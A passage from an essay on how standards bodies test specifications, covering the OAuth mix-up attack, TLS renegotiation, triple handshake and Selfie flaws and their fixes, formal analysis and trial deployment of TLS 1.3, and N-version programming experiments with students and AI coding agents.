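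3. The user logs in at Honest and approves the app. Honest sends her browser back to the app with the state and an authorization code.
4. The app finds the state correct. Its note records that she chose Rogue, so it sends the code to Rogue and asks for a token.
5. Rogue now has a code that unlocks the user's calendar at Honest.

If the app has no secret, Rogue exchanges the code for a token itself. If the app has one, the attacker can start his own session with the app, choose Honest, and insert the stolen code into the reply. The app then redeems the code with its secret and connects the victim's calendar to the attacker's account.

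The attack works because the reply in step 3 does not identify the server that sent it. The state ties the reply to a browser session but doesn't show whether Honest or Rogue produced the code. The app can rely only on its note, which became false when Rogue redirected the browser. Every program except Rogue follows the 2012 specification.

An alert user might notice that she chose Rogue but ended up at Honest. Another version of the attack removes that clue. The user chooses Honest, but an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network changes her choice to Rogue before it reaches the app, then alters the app's response so that her browser still goes to Honest. This works only if the initial connection to the app is unencrypted, which was realistic at the time because the user sends no password at that point and few people saw a need to protect it.

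### How formal analysis found it

In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) discovered the attack while trying to prove that OAuth was secure. They used their earlier mathematical model of the web, which represents browsers, servers and attackers as separate processes that exchange messages. The strongest attacker in the model controls the network and runs his own sites but can't break encryption.

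Fett and colleagues added OAuth to the model, with all four of its standard routes to a token running at the same time. They then set out to prove, roughly, that an attacker cannot reach a user's data, log in as the user, or trick the user's app into working with the attacker's account. A proof has to hold for every sequence of messages the model allows, including those no ordinary user would produce. Where they could not complete the proof, they looked for the sequence that broke it.

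"A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0" (2016) describes four attacks. Hammer had complained in 2012 that there was no actual protocol to analyze, and he was partly right, because the analysis had to fill gaps in RFC 6749 with the IETF's published security recommendations and best practice. This makes the attacks more serious, since they worked even against developers who had followed the additional advice.

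Another of the four came from the choice of redirect code, the number a web server includes when it sends a browser to a new address. Hardt had written that any redirect method was acceptable and "an implementation detail". Code 307, however, makes the browser repeat its previous request in full at the new address. If an authorization server used it immediately after the login form, the browser would send the username and password to the app, giving a malicious app the password that OAuth was supposed to keep from it. Fett and colleagues recommended requiring code 303, which makes the browser drop the form data.

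Researchers reproduced the mix-up attack on two separate programs: mod_auth_openidc, an add-on for the Apache web server, and pyoidc, a Python program. Both implemented OpenID Connect, so the extra rules of that profile did not prevent the attack. Both were vulnerable because neither the specification nor the usual advice told their developers to make the missing check, not because they shared a bug.

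Fett and colleagues credited Bansal and colleagues with an earlier attack of the same class, against social networks that checked return addresses too loosely. In 2015 Mainka, Mladenov and Schwenk described a similar attack on OpenID Connect that depended on a further weakness in the app. Fett and colleagues showed that the cause was in the standard and that careful implementation would not remove it. By then OAuth 2.0 had been published as a standard for more than three years, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft all used it.

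### Naming the issuer

Fett and colleagues proposed that the authorization server identify itself in its reply. After adding this and their other fixes to the model, they completed the proof for OAuth, though they noted that it did not extend to OpenID Connect. The IETF's working group confirmed the attacks and soon drafted a document with the remedy, but the remedy did not become an RFC until March 2022, with *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207; Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, 2022).

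The fix adds a value called iss, for "issuer", to the reply in step 3. It is a web address that identifies the authorization server. The app compares it, character by character, with the expected issuer's address and must reject the reply if they differ. In the attack, the app would expect Rogue's address, find Honest's, and stop before sending the code anywhere.

The issuer value needs no signature, because an attacker who could alter Honest's reply on its way to the app could also read the code in it and would not need a mix-up. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett did require apps to remember which servers send the issuer and to reject a reply from one of those servers if the issuer is missing. They also barred apps from accepting two servers with the same issuer value, since Rogue could otherwise register under Honest's.

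The repair was designed to work with old software, which ignores any value in a reply that it doesn't recognize, so servers can start sending the issuer without breaking anything. But an app that doesn't check the issuer will also keep working with every server, and will remain as vulnerable as before.

### The current guidance

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), published in January as RFC 9700, collected the accumulated lessons. An app that uses more than one authorization server must now defend against mix-up attacks, preferably with the issuer value. A separate return address for each server is a fallback, because an attacker may be able to get around it. Apps must no longer collect the user's password and exchange it for a token, which RFC 6749 had allowed. They should also normally avoid the implicit grant, which sends the token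 itself through the browser.

RFC 9700 tightens several requirements that were previously loose. For example, authorization servers must compare return addresses exactly, with a small exception for apps on the user's own device. They must also support PKCE, in which the app creates a new secret for each request and presents it when redeeming the authorization code, so a thief who has only the code can't exchange it. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledged that following the guidance may break interoperability with existing systems, but recommended upgrading anyway.

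They also explained that OAuth's designers had assumed fixed relationships, in which a developer knew the server's address when setting up the app. That assumption failed as apps began to connect to many providers, sometimes ones they had never dealt with before. An app that uses a single authorization server is safe from mix-up attacks but becomes vulnerable when it adds a second.

The working group is adding these rules to a new version, OAuth 2.1. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2024) is a draft replacement for RFC 6749. In January 2026, members were still arguing about whether OAuth 2.1 should make the issuer value mandatory. Supporters pointed out that few servers send it and said that authorization servers should carry the burden because their operators usually understand OAuth better than app developers do. Skeptics replied that many servers publish no file from which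 an app could learn the correct value, so separate return addresses would protect more existing systems.

Researchers keep finding attacks. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), drafted in December 2025, extends RFC 9700 less than a year after it appeared to cover threats discovered since the earlier documents. The 2016 proof still holds for the system that Fett and colleagues modeled, but it could not cover ways of using OAuth that the model left out.

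### What a two-implementation test would have caught

When the IETF published OAuth 2.0 as a Proposed Standard in 2012, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter had all built some version of it. But no two teams had built an app and a server from the text alone that could connect without private arrangements. If the working group had needed such a pair, it would have had to define how apps register with servers and find their addresses, or at least publish a profile that did, before finishing. Standards for automatic registration and for a file listing a server's addresses followed in 2015 and 2018.

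The security flaws are another matter, as the table shows.

| Flaw | Would honest, interoperating software reveal it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined registration, addresses and permission names | Yes, the app can't connect without outside help | Connect an app to an unfamiliar server using only the text |
| Session fixation in OAuth 1.0 | No, the same person starts and approves each request | Have one person start a request and another approve it |
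| Password forwarded by redirect code 307 | No, the user returns to the app as expected | Inspect what the browser sends to the app after login |
| Mix-up | No, each server handles its own logins correctly | Have one server redirect the browser to another |
| App that ignores the issuer value | No, it accepts every genuine reply | Send the app a reply with the wrong issuer |

Each of the four security tests needs a participant who misbehaves or a tester who checks more than whether the login succeeded. None takes much work. A single developer could build a simulated Rogue in an afternoon, and certification software can do the same job for every product it examines. But before anyone knew of the mix-up attack, testers had no reason to build Rogue. The simplest OAuth test with honest participants needs only one authorization server, and the attack requires at least two.

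## TLS: shared flaws, and a version analysed before publication

By 2009 many teams had implemented TLS independently, and their programs worked together across the internet. Attackers could still exploit a flaw in its design, and every library that followed the specification was exposed. A defender of the two-implementation rule could blame the survival of OAuth's mix-up attack on a specification that few outsiders could have implemented from the text alone, but that explanation doesn't apply to TLS.

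TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts the connection between two programs, usually a browser and a website, so that no one on the network between them can read or alter the traffic. Before sending any data, the programs exchange a set of messages called the handshake. The client (here the browser) lists the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. Each side sends a random number. The server also sends a certificate, a signed statement that ties its name to a cryptographic key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. Both sides then compute the same secret keys, and each ends with a Finished message, which contains a check value computed from the handshake messages. If someone has tampered with the handshake, the check values don't match and the connection fails.

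Netscape released the ancestor of TLS, called SSL, in 1995. The IETF took it over and had reached TLS 1.2 by 2008.

### Two flaws in the design

Up to version 1.2, either side could start a new handshake inside an existing connection, a feature called renegotiation. A web server might use it when a visitor who has been reading public pages asks for a protected one, and the server needs a certificate from her to establish who she is. The new handshake travels under the encryption that the old one set up, but nothing else tied the two together. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*, described how an attacker could use the gap, which Ray had reported in 2009. At a bank, the attack would go like this:

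1. A customer's browser starts to connect to her bank. An attacker who controls part of the network holds back its messages.
2. The attacker opens his own connection to the bank, completes a handshake, and sends the first part of a request to pay him money.
3. He then passes the customer's handshake through his connection. Her browser is performing its first handshake, but the bank's server treats it as a renegotiation.
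4. Her browser sends its own request, with the cookie that identifies her. The server joins it to the attacker's unfinished request and makes the payment in her name.

The attack works even though the attacker can't read anything the customer sends after step 3. Her browser and the bank's server both followed the specification, which gave the server no way to check that one client had performed both handshakes. Testers who ran two correct libraries together would have seen renegotiation work, because without an attacker one client does perform both. Renegotiation dates back at least to SSL 3.0, which Netscape released in 1996, so the flaw lasted about thirteen years.

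The repair binds the new handshake to the old one. In a renegotiation, the client must now include the Finished value it sent in the previous handshake, and the server must compare it with its own record. In the attack, the customer's browser sends an empty value because it has had no previous handshake, so the server refuses the renegotiation.

Old software made the repair hard to introduce. A client can't tell whether a server without the repair is vulnerable or refuses all renegotiation. Rescorla and colleagues concluded that, during the transition, no client could rule out the attack and still connect to every server.

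Four years later, *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) showed that the repair had failed. It presented an attack that worked on fully patched TLS 1.2 and used only standard features of the protocol. Suppose Alice uses the same client certificate at several sites, including her bank, and Charlie runs a malicious site.

1. Alice connects to Charlie. Charlie connects to the bank at the same time and copies each side's random number to the other. Alice's client chooses a secret and encrypts it for Charlie, who decrypts it and encrypts it again for the bank.
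2. Alice's client later reconnects with a shortened handshake, which TLS offers to returning visitors. It relies on the secret from the earlier session and leaves out certificates. Charlie passes the messages between Alice and the bank unchanged, so his two connections end with identical Finished values.
3. Charlie sends the bank a request that needs a client certificate, and the bank starts a renegotiation. Charlie passes it on to Alice. Her client includes the previous Finished value, as the 2010 repair requires, and it matches the bank's record. The client signs with her certificate, and the bank attributes to Alice whatever Charlie sent earlier on that connection.

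The cause lay in the formula for the master secret, the value from which TLS derives its keys. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, gave the old formula and a replacement. In simplified form, with PRF standing for a function that scrambles its inputs into a key:

- Old: master secret = PRF(client's secret, "master secret", both random numbers)
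- New: master secret = PRF(client's secret, "extended master secret", hash of the handshake messages)

The old formula did not depend on the server's certificate, so Charlie could give two sessions with different servers the same master secret. The new formula uses a hash, or short digest, of the handshake messages up to that point, including the certificates. Alice saw Charlie's certificate and Charlie saw the bank's, so the two master secrets now differ.

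Charlie could also match the secrets when a server insisted on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which neither side sends the secret. The bank sends a modulus *p*, a base *g* and a public value *P* = *g*^*k* mod *p*, where *k* is its private number. Charlie gives Alice the modulus *P*(*P* − 1) in place of *p*. Because *P*² − *P* equals that modulus, *P*² leaves the remainder *P*, and so does every higher power. Alice's client raises *P* to its own private number and gets *P*, whatever that number is. Charlie sends the bank *g* as the client's public value, so the bank computes *g*^*k* mod *p*, which is also *P*.

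A client that tested whether the modulus was prime would have stopped this variant. Separate teams wrote the mainstream libraries from the same text, and all of them left out the full test because they considered it too slow.

Bhargavan and colleagues blamed the protocol only in part, because the attack also needs a client that lets the server's identity change in the middle of a connection, from Charlie to the bank. They tested browsers, mail programs, VPN clients and other software, and the vast majority accepted the change silently.

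Mathematical proofs of several security properties of the TLS handshake had not revealed the problem either. The attack needs shortened handshakes and renegotiation together, and most of the proofs ignored both. Of the later proofs, one covered only shortened handshakes and another only renegotiation. A third covered both, but relied on the application to handle a change of identity correctly.

### Bugs that a comparison of libraries found

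Having many implementations did help with faults that one library has and others don't. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Brubaker, Jana and colleagues used differential testing, which checks libraries against one another, to study how clients decide whether to accept a server's certificate. A mistake in that decision lets an impostor pose as the server.

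The rules for validating certificates are intricate. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to issue certificates, may authorize a smaller authority to issue them too, with limits on how far that power extends. Each certificate has a validity period, a list of permitted uses, and optional extensions, some marked critical. A client must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognize a critical extension.

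Brubaker and colleagues collected 243,246 certificates by scanning the internet. Their program recombined parts of these at random, along with some invented parts, to produce 8,127,600 "frankencerts". Software could parse each one, but most of the combinations would never occur in practice. The researchers gave every frankencert to a set of TLS libraries and recorded which libraries accepted it. They didn't need to know in advance which ones should be accepted, because a disagreement meant that at least two libraries had implemented the rules differently.

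The libraries disagreed in 208 distinct ways, which the researchers traced to 15 root causes. A few were harmless, in places where the standard leaves a choice, but others were serious. MatrixSSL, a library for small devices, treated anyone holding a certificate in an obsolete format as a certificate authority, which let them impersonate any website. GnuTLS had almost the same flaw because its code cleared one setting but not a related one. PolarSSL ignored the date a certificate becomes valid.

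The libraries' own tests were unlikely to catch these faults. NSS, the library Firefox uses, came with 64 test certificates, and MatrixSSL came with nine. Most of the faults appeared only with certificates that nobody had issued but an attacker could make. Several of the libraries, including MatrixSSL, had passed a US government certification for cryptographic products.

When libraries disagree, the majority can be wrong. In one case, an authority was allowed to issue certificates only to end users, and it issued one to an end user that was also marked as an authority's. The standard allows this, but every library rejected the certificate except GnuTLS, which had implemented the rule correctly, and MatrixSSL, which ignored such limits altogether. The researchers had to read the standard and the source code to determine which libraries were right. They also noted that differential testing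 misses any mistake that every implementation shares, so it would not have found the renegotiation flaw.

When software competes on connecting to everything, a careful implementation can look broken to its users. GnuTLS's developers replied that the library had once checked whether a certificate's permitted uses covered the use at hand. They removed the check after users with faulty certificates complained, partly because other libraries didn't make the check and accepted those certificates.

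### Drafting TLS 1.3

Until 2011 the IETF's TLS group mostly dealt with attacks as they appeared, by publishing an extension or including a patch in the next version. Then practical attacks began to appear faster than it could handle this way. In spring 2014 the group started work on TLS 1.3 and asked academic researchers to examine the design before release. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017) calls this "analysis-prior-to-deployment".

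The group went through 28 numbered drafts before Rescorla published the result as RFC 8446 in August 2018. Developers implemented the drafts as they came out. Google and Mozilla added them to their browsers' libraries, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, switched one on for its customers in September 2016. Each draft had its own version number in the handshake, so programs built from different drafts would not try to talk to each other, and developers would not mistake a change in the text for a bug. This practice takes almost no effort and is worth copying for anyone collecting implementation evidence on a draft that is still changing.

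Frequent changes caused more trouble for the researchers than for the developers. Each large revision amounted to a new protocol, so an analysis could be out of date within a few months.

### What formal analysis found before publication

In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2016), Cremers, Horvat and colleagues used the kind of formal analysis that exposed OAuth's mix-up attack. In Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, they wrote each action of a client, server or attacker as a rule that gives what the participant must already hold and what it then sends.

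The researchers then state a goal. One example is that if a client finishes a handshake with a given server, that server took part in it. Tamarin searches for a sequence of actions that breaks the goal, and can prove that none exists for any number of simultaneous connections. For a protocol as large as TLS, people have to guide the search by proving many intermediate statements.

Draft 10 passed. The group also wanted to let a server ask for the client's certificate after the handshake was over, a replacement for one use of renegotiation. When Cremers and colleagues added this to their model, they found that Charlie could impersonate Alice again:

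1. Alice has connected to Charlie before, and Charlie to the bank, so each pair already shares a key for reconnecting. The two keys are different.
2. Alice reconnects to Charlie, and Charlie reconnects to the bank, copying the random numbers across. The Finished messages on the two connections differ because they depend on the keys, so Charlie computes each one himself.
3. Charlie asks the bank for something that needs a client certificate. The bank requests one, and Charlie passes the request to Alice. Her client signs a hash of the handshake messages without the Finished messages. Everything else in the two handshakes is the same, so her signature is valid at the bank, which accepts Charlie as Alice.

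From draft 11, the signature also covers the Finished messages, so Alice's signature no longer works on Charlie's other connection. Somebody had already suggested this change, but the group had not known that security depended on it, and an editor could reasonably have removed it later to simplify the draft. The analysis found the attack before the feature entered the draft, when the fix required changing a few lines and no deployed software.

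By 2017 the group had reached draft 21, and the protocol had changed so much that the researchers built a new model. The work took about three months, and some proofs needed 100 gigabytes of memory. The researchers proved most of the security properties the draft claimed, in every handshake mode and any combination of modes. They did not cover protection against being forced back to an older version of TLS or protection of the participants' identities, and they assumed that the cryptography itself was perfect.

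Cremers and colleagues published an annotated copy of the specification that shows how they modelled each part and what they skipped. The site, *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, lists the chapters on error messages and on the encryption of ordinary data as notable gaps. Outsiders can check there whether a proof covers a particular feature, without having to learn Tamarin. Standards bodies should ask for this form of evidence, because readers learn very little from the phrase "formally verified" alone.

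The new model also revealed that a server may ask for a client's certificate, reject it silently, and carry on with the connection. The client can't tell. If the server keeps data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an open log, a client whose certificate was rejected may send confidential records, which the server will write to the log. The group decided not to fix this fault and left it to applications to confirm the client's status. Two correct implementations will show the same behavior, and the connection will appear normal at both ends.

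### What trial deployment found

No proof could have shown whether TLS 1.3 would get through real networks. The earliest trouble came from servers. A TLS client used to announce the highest version it supported, and an older server was supposed to reply with the highest version they had in common. Rescorla and colleagues had restated this rule in 2010 along with their repair. Even so, a few percent of servers broke off the connection when a client announced a version they did not recognize. This fault had caused no trouble for years because no client had yet announced a higher version.

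The group stopped using that field to negotiate versions. In TLS 1.3 it always contains the number for TLS 1.2, and the client lists the versions it supports in an extension, which most old servers correctly ignore. Google's engineers later added a precaution that became a separate standard. Chrome puts random meaningless values in its lists of supported options, so that a server that can't handle unfamiliar values fails immediately and its developers find out.

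Middleboxes, the devices that companies and schools often install between browser and server to inspect or filter traffic, were harder to deal with. When Google turned on TLS 1.3 in Chrome 56 in early 2017, security proxies made by Blue Coat cut the connections. Schools with many Chromebooks were among the users who lost access, and Google turned TLS 1.3 off again. The proxies did not take part in the protocol. They had been built to expect handshakes that looked like TLS 1.2, and no specification defined how they should handle anything else.

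Browser makers spent much of 2017 trying variants of the handshake on their own users and counting how many connections failed. Draft 22, published in November, included the changes that worked, most of which make the handshake look to a middlebox like a returning visitor's shortened TLS 1.2 handshake. The client sends a session number that TLS 1.3 doesn't need, and the server repeats it. Both sides may send a message that used to signal a switch to encryption, and the receiver ignores it. The server's first reply has the same layout as in TLS 1.2. With these changes, connections failed about as often as they did with the older version, so Chrome and Firefox could turn TLS 1.3 on for everyone.

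Rescorla wrote in an appendix to RFC 8446 that field measurements had found a significant number of middleboxes misbehaving with TLS 1.3, which is why its handshake can be made to look like a TLS 1.2 handshake. This change came after Cremers and colleagues had analysed draft 21, but it didn't alter how the two sides compute their keys.

Laboratory tests between libraries would not have exposed the problem, because laboratories don't have the ten-year-old proxies still running on networks such as those in schools. The trials worked only because Google and Mozilla could try a draft on millions of people and count the failures. A small group writing a new standard needs partners with that many users.

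### The Selfie attack

In 2019, less than a year after TLS 1.3 was published, *Selfie*, by Drucker and Gueron, described an attack on the protocol that the earlier proofs had not covered. The attack concerns pre-shared keys, which are secret keys that two machines hold before they connect. The machines may keep such a key from an earlier handshake, or an administrator may install it on both, in which case it is called an external key. A machine treats a message protected by the key as coming from a sender that also holds it, so the handshake can skip certificates, which saves time.

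Suppose two storage machines, North and South, share an external key, and each can act as client or server. North starts a handshake with South, but an attacker on the network sends North's messages back to North, without reading them or breaking any cipher. North's server side finds that the messages were made with the right key and answers them. The attacker returns the answers to North's client side, and the handshake succeeds. If North then sends the instruction "delete your copy, I have a good one", the attacker returns that too, and North deletes its own copy.

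Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, one of the most widely used TLS libraries, but the weakness was in the protocol, which doesn't require participants to identify themselves in every message. They traced the oversight to the assumptions of the existing security proofs and proposed an enhanced model that includes the missing assumptions. Kobeissi (2019), in *selfie attack*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, was not surprised that earlier verification work had missed the attack, because it had looked for other classes of attack with much more damaging consequences. That is a fair defense of the researchers, but an administrator who relied on the proofs and put one key on many machines could still have been vulnerable.

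In 2022 the IETF published RFC 9258, on importing external keys into TLS 1.3, with an appendix that attributes the Selfie attack to misuse. TLS assumes that only one client and one server know each key. If a whole group shares a key, a machine can confirm only that the other party belongs to the group, and that party could be the machine itself. An application can avoid this by including the names of the intended client and server when it derives the key. North would then use one key for connections to South and another for connections from South, so its own messages would fail if an attacker sent them back.

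### Analysis of later changes

A proof applies to one version of a text, and the TLS group keeps adding extensions. To decide which additions need new analysis, the group's chairs set up a panel of specialists, the Formal Analysis Triage Team. The panel considers whether each new draft changes the assumptions behind earlier proofs. If it does, the panel advises whether to update the analysis, what kind to use, and how long it might take. The chairs put a document on combining certificates with external pre-shared keys first in the queue.

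IETF's *TLS FATT*, a set of slides from 2024, describes how the panel works. Its membership is public but its deliberations are private, and each draft has one member as its point of contact. The panel advises the working group but can't block a draft. The working group decides by consensus whether to require an analysis before the final round of comments. This is less demanding than requiring a proof for every change, and it suits a body that relies on volunteers, since few people can do the work.

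IETF's *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), a proposal from individuals who do such analyses, criticised the process in May for slow responses, difficulty in contacting the panel, and allowing other working groups that deal with TLS to bypass it. The panel also deliberates in private, so outsiders see its advice but not the reasons its members gave each other. This makes it a poor model where the public must be able to check the judgment.

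The main text has also been revised, and Rescorla's new edition, RFC 9846, replaced RFC 8446 in July 2026. According to the RFC Editor's announcement, it makes obsolete the TLS 1.2 specification and the 2015 repair for the triple handshake attack as well. By 27 July, the IETF's page for RFC 9846 had a tag for reported errors.

The table sets the four kinds of check against the flaws in this history.

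| Check | What it found in TLS | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Second implementation | Faults that stop honest programs from connecting | Renegotiation and triple handshake flaws, which all correct libraries shared |
| Differential testing | 208 disagreements over certificates, from 15 causes | Any mistake common to all the libraries |
| Formal analysis | Impersonation of a client through a feature planned for TLS 1.3; clients unable to tell whether a server had accepted their certificate | Triple handshake and Selfie, which fell outside the models; middleboxes |
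| Trial deployment | Servers that refused unknown version numbers; middleboxes that cut TLS 1.3 connections | Attacks that leave connections working |

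## Judging whether two implementations are independent

Separate teams wrote the TLS libraries that all skipped the same prime-number check, so a reviewer cannot treat two implementations as independent just because different companies built them. The IETF's 2009 definition requires different people, organizations, code and protocol libraries. Reviewers should also check whether both teams relied on private advice from the specification's editors or used the same AI model to write their code.

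| Do the two share... | What this can hide | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Code? | A misreading that traveled with the code | Both development histories, and a search for matching passages |
| Libraries? | A gap in the text that the library fills | A list of the libraries each one uses, marking any that carry out part of the specification |
| Authors? | Decisions that nobody wrote down | The builders' names, and whether any of them worked on the specification |
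| An employer? | Questions that colleagues settled in conversation | Employers, contractors and funders |
| Advice from the editors? | An unclear clause that an editor explained privately | A log of every question and answer |
| An AI model? | The same guess at an unclear clause | The name and version of each model that wrote or reviewed code, with its instructions |

Some kinds of sharing matter only in the part under test. Two agents can use the same library to encrypt their traffic and still give good evidence about an agent protocol that runs on top of it. But if the shared library does what the specification describes, as SQLite did for Web SQL, the two count as one implementation. A shared employer is less serious than shared code, and a reviewer might accept two teams in one company that can show they never spoke. But two companies that used the same AI model would pass all four parts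 of the 2009 definition.

A pair that shares nothing on the list can still make the same mistakes, as an experiment in the 1980s showed.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

N-version programming is a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system acts on the answer most of them give. Swedish State Railways used a variant with two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red whenever the results differed. If both programs made the same mistake, the lights would stay green. The method's promised gains depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

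Students wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program takes simulated radar readings, checks them against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email, to avoid giving hints in conversation. If a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version.

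Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million test cases. They did so in 1,255, roughly ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

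All of the common faults appeared at both universities, so distance did not prevent them. Experience did not prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared mistakes about geometry and rounding. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. A standards body, however, is looking for misreadings of unclear text. People who make the same mistakes in geometry probably also tend to misread a sentence in the same way, but Knight and Leveson did not test that.

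### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an originator of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They said that its student programmers had followed a casual process on a very small program, with too little testing and no documented rules for keeping programmers apart. In UCLA's own study, six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical. Another 11 faults were found later, including one more identical pair.

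In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their isolation rules matched UCLA's and that some of their programmers had worked 3,000 miles apart. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because some of their versions had failed on the same inputs due to unrelated faults in different parts of the program. UCLA had not reported how often its own versions failed together. Four universities working with NASA had written 20 versions of a program by a method close to UCLA's. A group that included one of the critics ran those versions on 921,000 cases and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

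Knight and Leveson had the better evidence, but their conclusion was narrower than people often assume. They rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently for one program and advised caution, but never claimed that extra versions are useless. In their data, a majority vote among three versions failed in about 4 of 100,000 cases, compared with about 70 for a single version.

One criticism relevant to standards work came from Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, who objected that the experiment counted a joint failure even when the versions gave different wrong answers. Comparing the versions would reveal such a failure because their answers would disagree. The objection is weak here because each of the program's 241 outputs is a yes or a no, so two versions that get the same output wrong must give the same answer. When Knight and Leveson's group repeated the vote output by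 output, the results did not change.

A very detailed specification leaves less room for misreading, but any error in the method it prescribes will appear in every implementation, as the flawed formula for the TLS master secret did. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's was six pages long and described only what the program had to do. The UCLA team noticed that its programmers mostly implemented each diagram from top to bottom.

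In their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming two versions are independent at the level of reliability that life-critical software needs. So a reviewer mostly has to judge independence from how the builders worked.

### How often a second reader exposes an unclear clause

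Simple arithmetic shows how much sharing costs. Assume that a clause has one right reading and one wrong one, and that each reader misreads it with probability *q*. A test between two implementations exposes the problem only if one builder reads the clause correctly and the other does not. The first can be wrong and the second right, with probability *q*(1 − *q*), or the reverse, with the same probability:

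chance that two readers disagree = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

If each reader has a 20 percent chance of misreading an unclear clause (*q* = 0.2), two independent readers disagree about it 32 percent of the time. They both read it correctly 64 percent of the time and both misread it 4 percent of the time. In either case their programs work together and the clause stays unclear, so even two fully independent builders miss the problem about two times in three. A third reader raises the chance of a disagreement to 48 percent, because the problem goes unnoticed only if all three are right (51.2 percent) or all three are wrong (0.8 percent).

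If two readers each have a 20 percent chance of misreading a clause and work independently, the chance that they disagree is 0.32 and the chance that both misread it is 0.04. If the second reader instead copies the first one's reading 60 percent of the time, the chance that they disagree falls to 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.128, and the chance that both misread the clause rises to 0.136. They are then slightly more likely to agree on the wrong reading than to discover the problem. Copying can happen through borrowed code, but relying on the same textbook or asking the same editor has the same effect.

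In practice, one of the two implementations is often the reference implementation, whose builders already know what the clause means. This pair disagrees whenever the outsider misreads the clause, which happens with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.2, it exposes a misreading less often than two outsiders would. But if nine outsiders in ten misread the clause, two outsiders disagree only 18 percent of the time, while an outsider and the reference implementation disagree 90 percent of the time. A careful rule would require two outside implementations, tested against each other and against the reference implementation.

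Measured figures can replace the guess about copying. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out a standard formula for how often two judges make the same error, given their error rates and the correlation *ρ* between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. When both readers have the same error rate, the formula implies

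chance that two readers disagree = 2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*)

so a correlation of 0.6 has the same effect as copying 60 percent of the time. If all three pairs among three readers have the same correlation, the third reader always raises the chance by half.

### When AI writes the second implementation

A long-standing excuse for having only one implementation is that nobody will pay for another, and this ended the attempt to standardize Web SQL. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the cost of writing several versions used to rise roughly in proportion to their number, and language models have sharply reduced it. A working group can now have a language model write a second implementation from its draft, and another when the draft changes.

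Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original missile specification to five coding agents, running 23 models between them, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases, and 27 of those passed all of a million further cases. But two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the versions had failed independently.

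The same faults appeared across languages and companies. Of the 158 pairs in which the two versions came from different agents and both had failures to compare, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. Ron and colleagues traced most errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. That fits a smaller group of faults in comparing angles, where the specification allowed two methods that give different results after rounding. The circle mistake, as they describe it, looks more like a geometry error than a result of unclear wording.

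Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. This is less reassuring for a standards body than for an engineer, because the failures that remain after voting are those most of the group shared, which a comparison can't find.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines which changes make AI-written programs fail more independently. It compares solutions that 12 models wrote for 224 programming problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. Voting among three versions achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The figure was 27 percent when one model wrote all three versions and 44 percent when at least two models took part. Changing the language helped a little,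 and changing the instructions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, which specifications also tend not to cover.

### How often models make the same error

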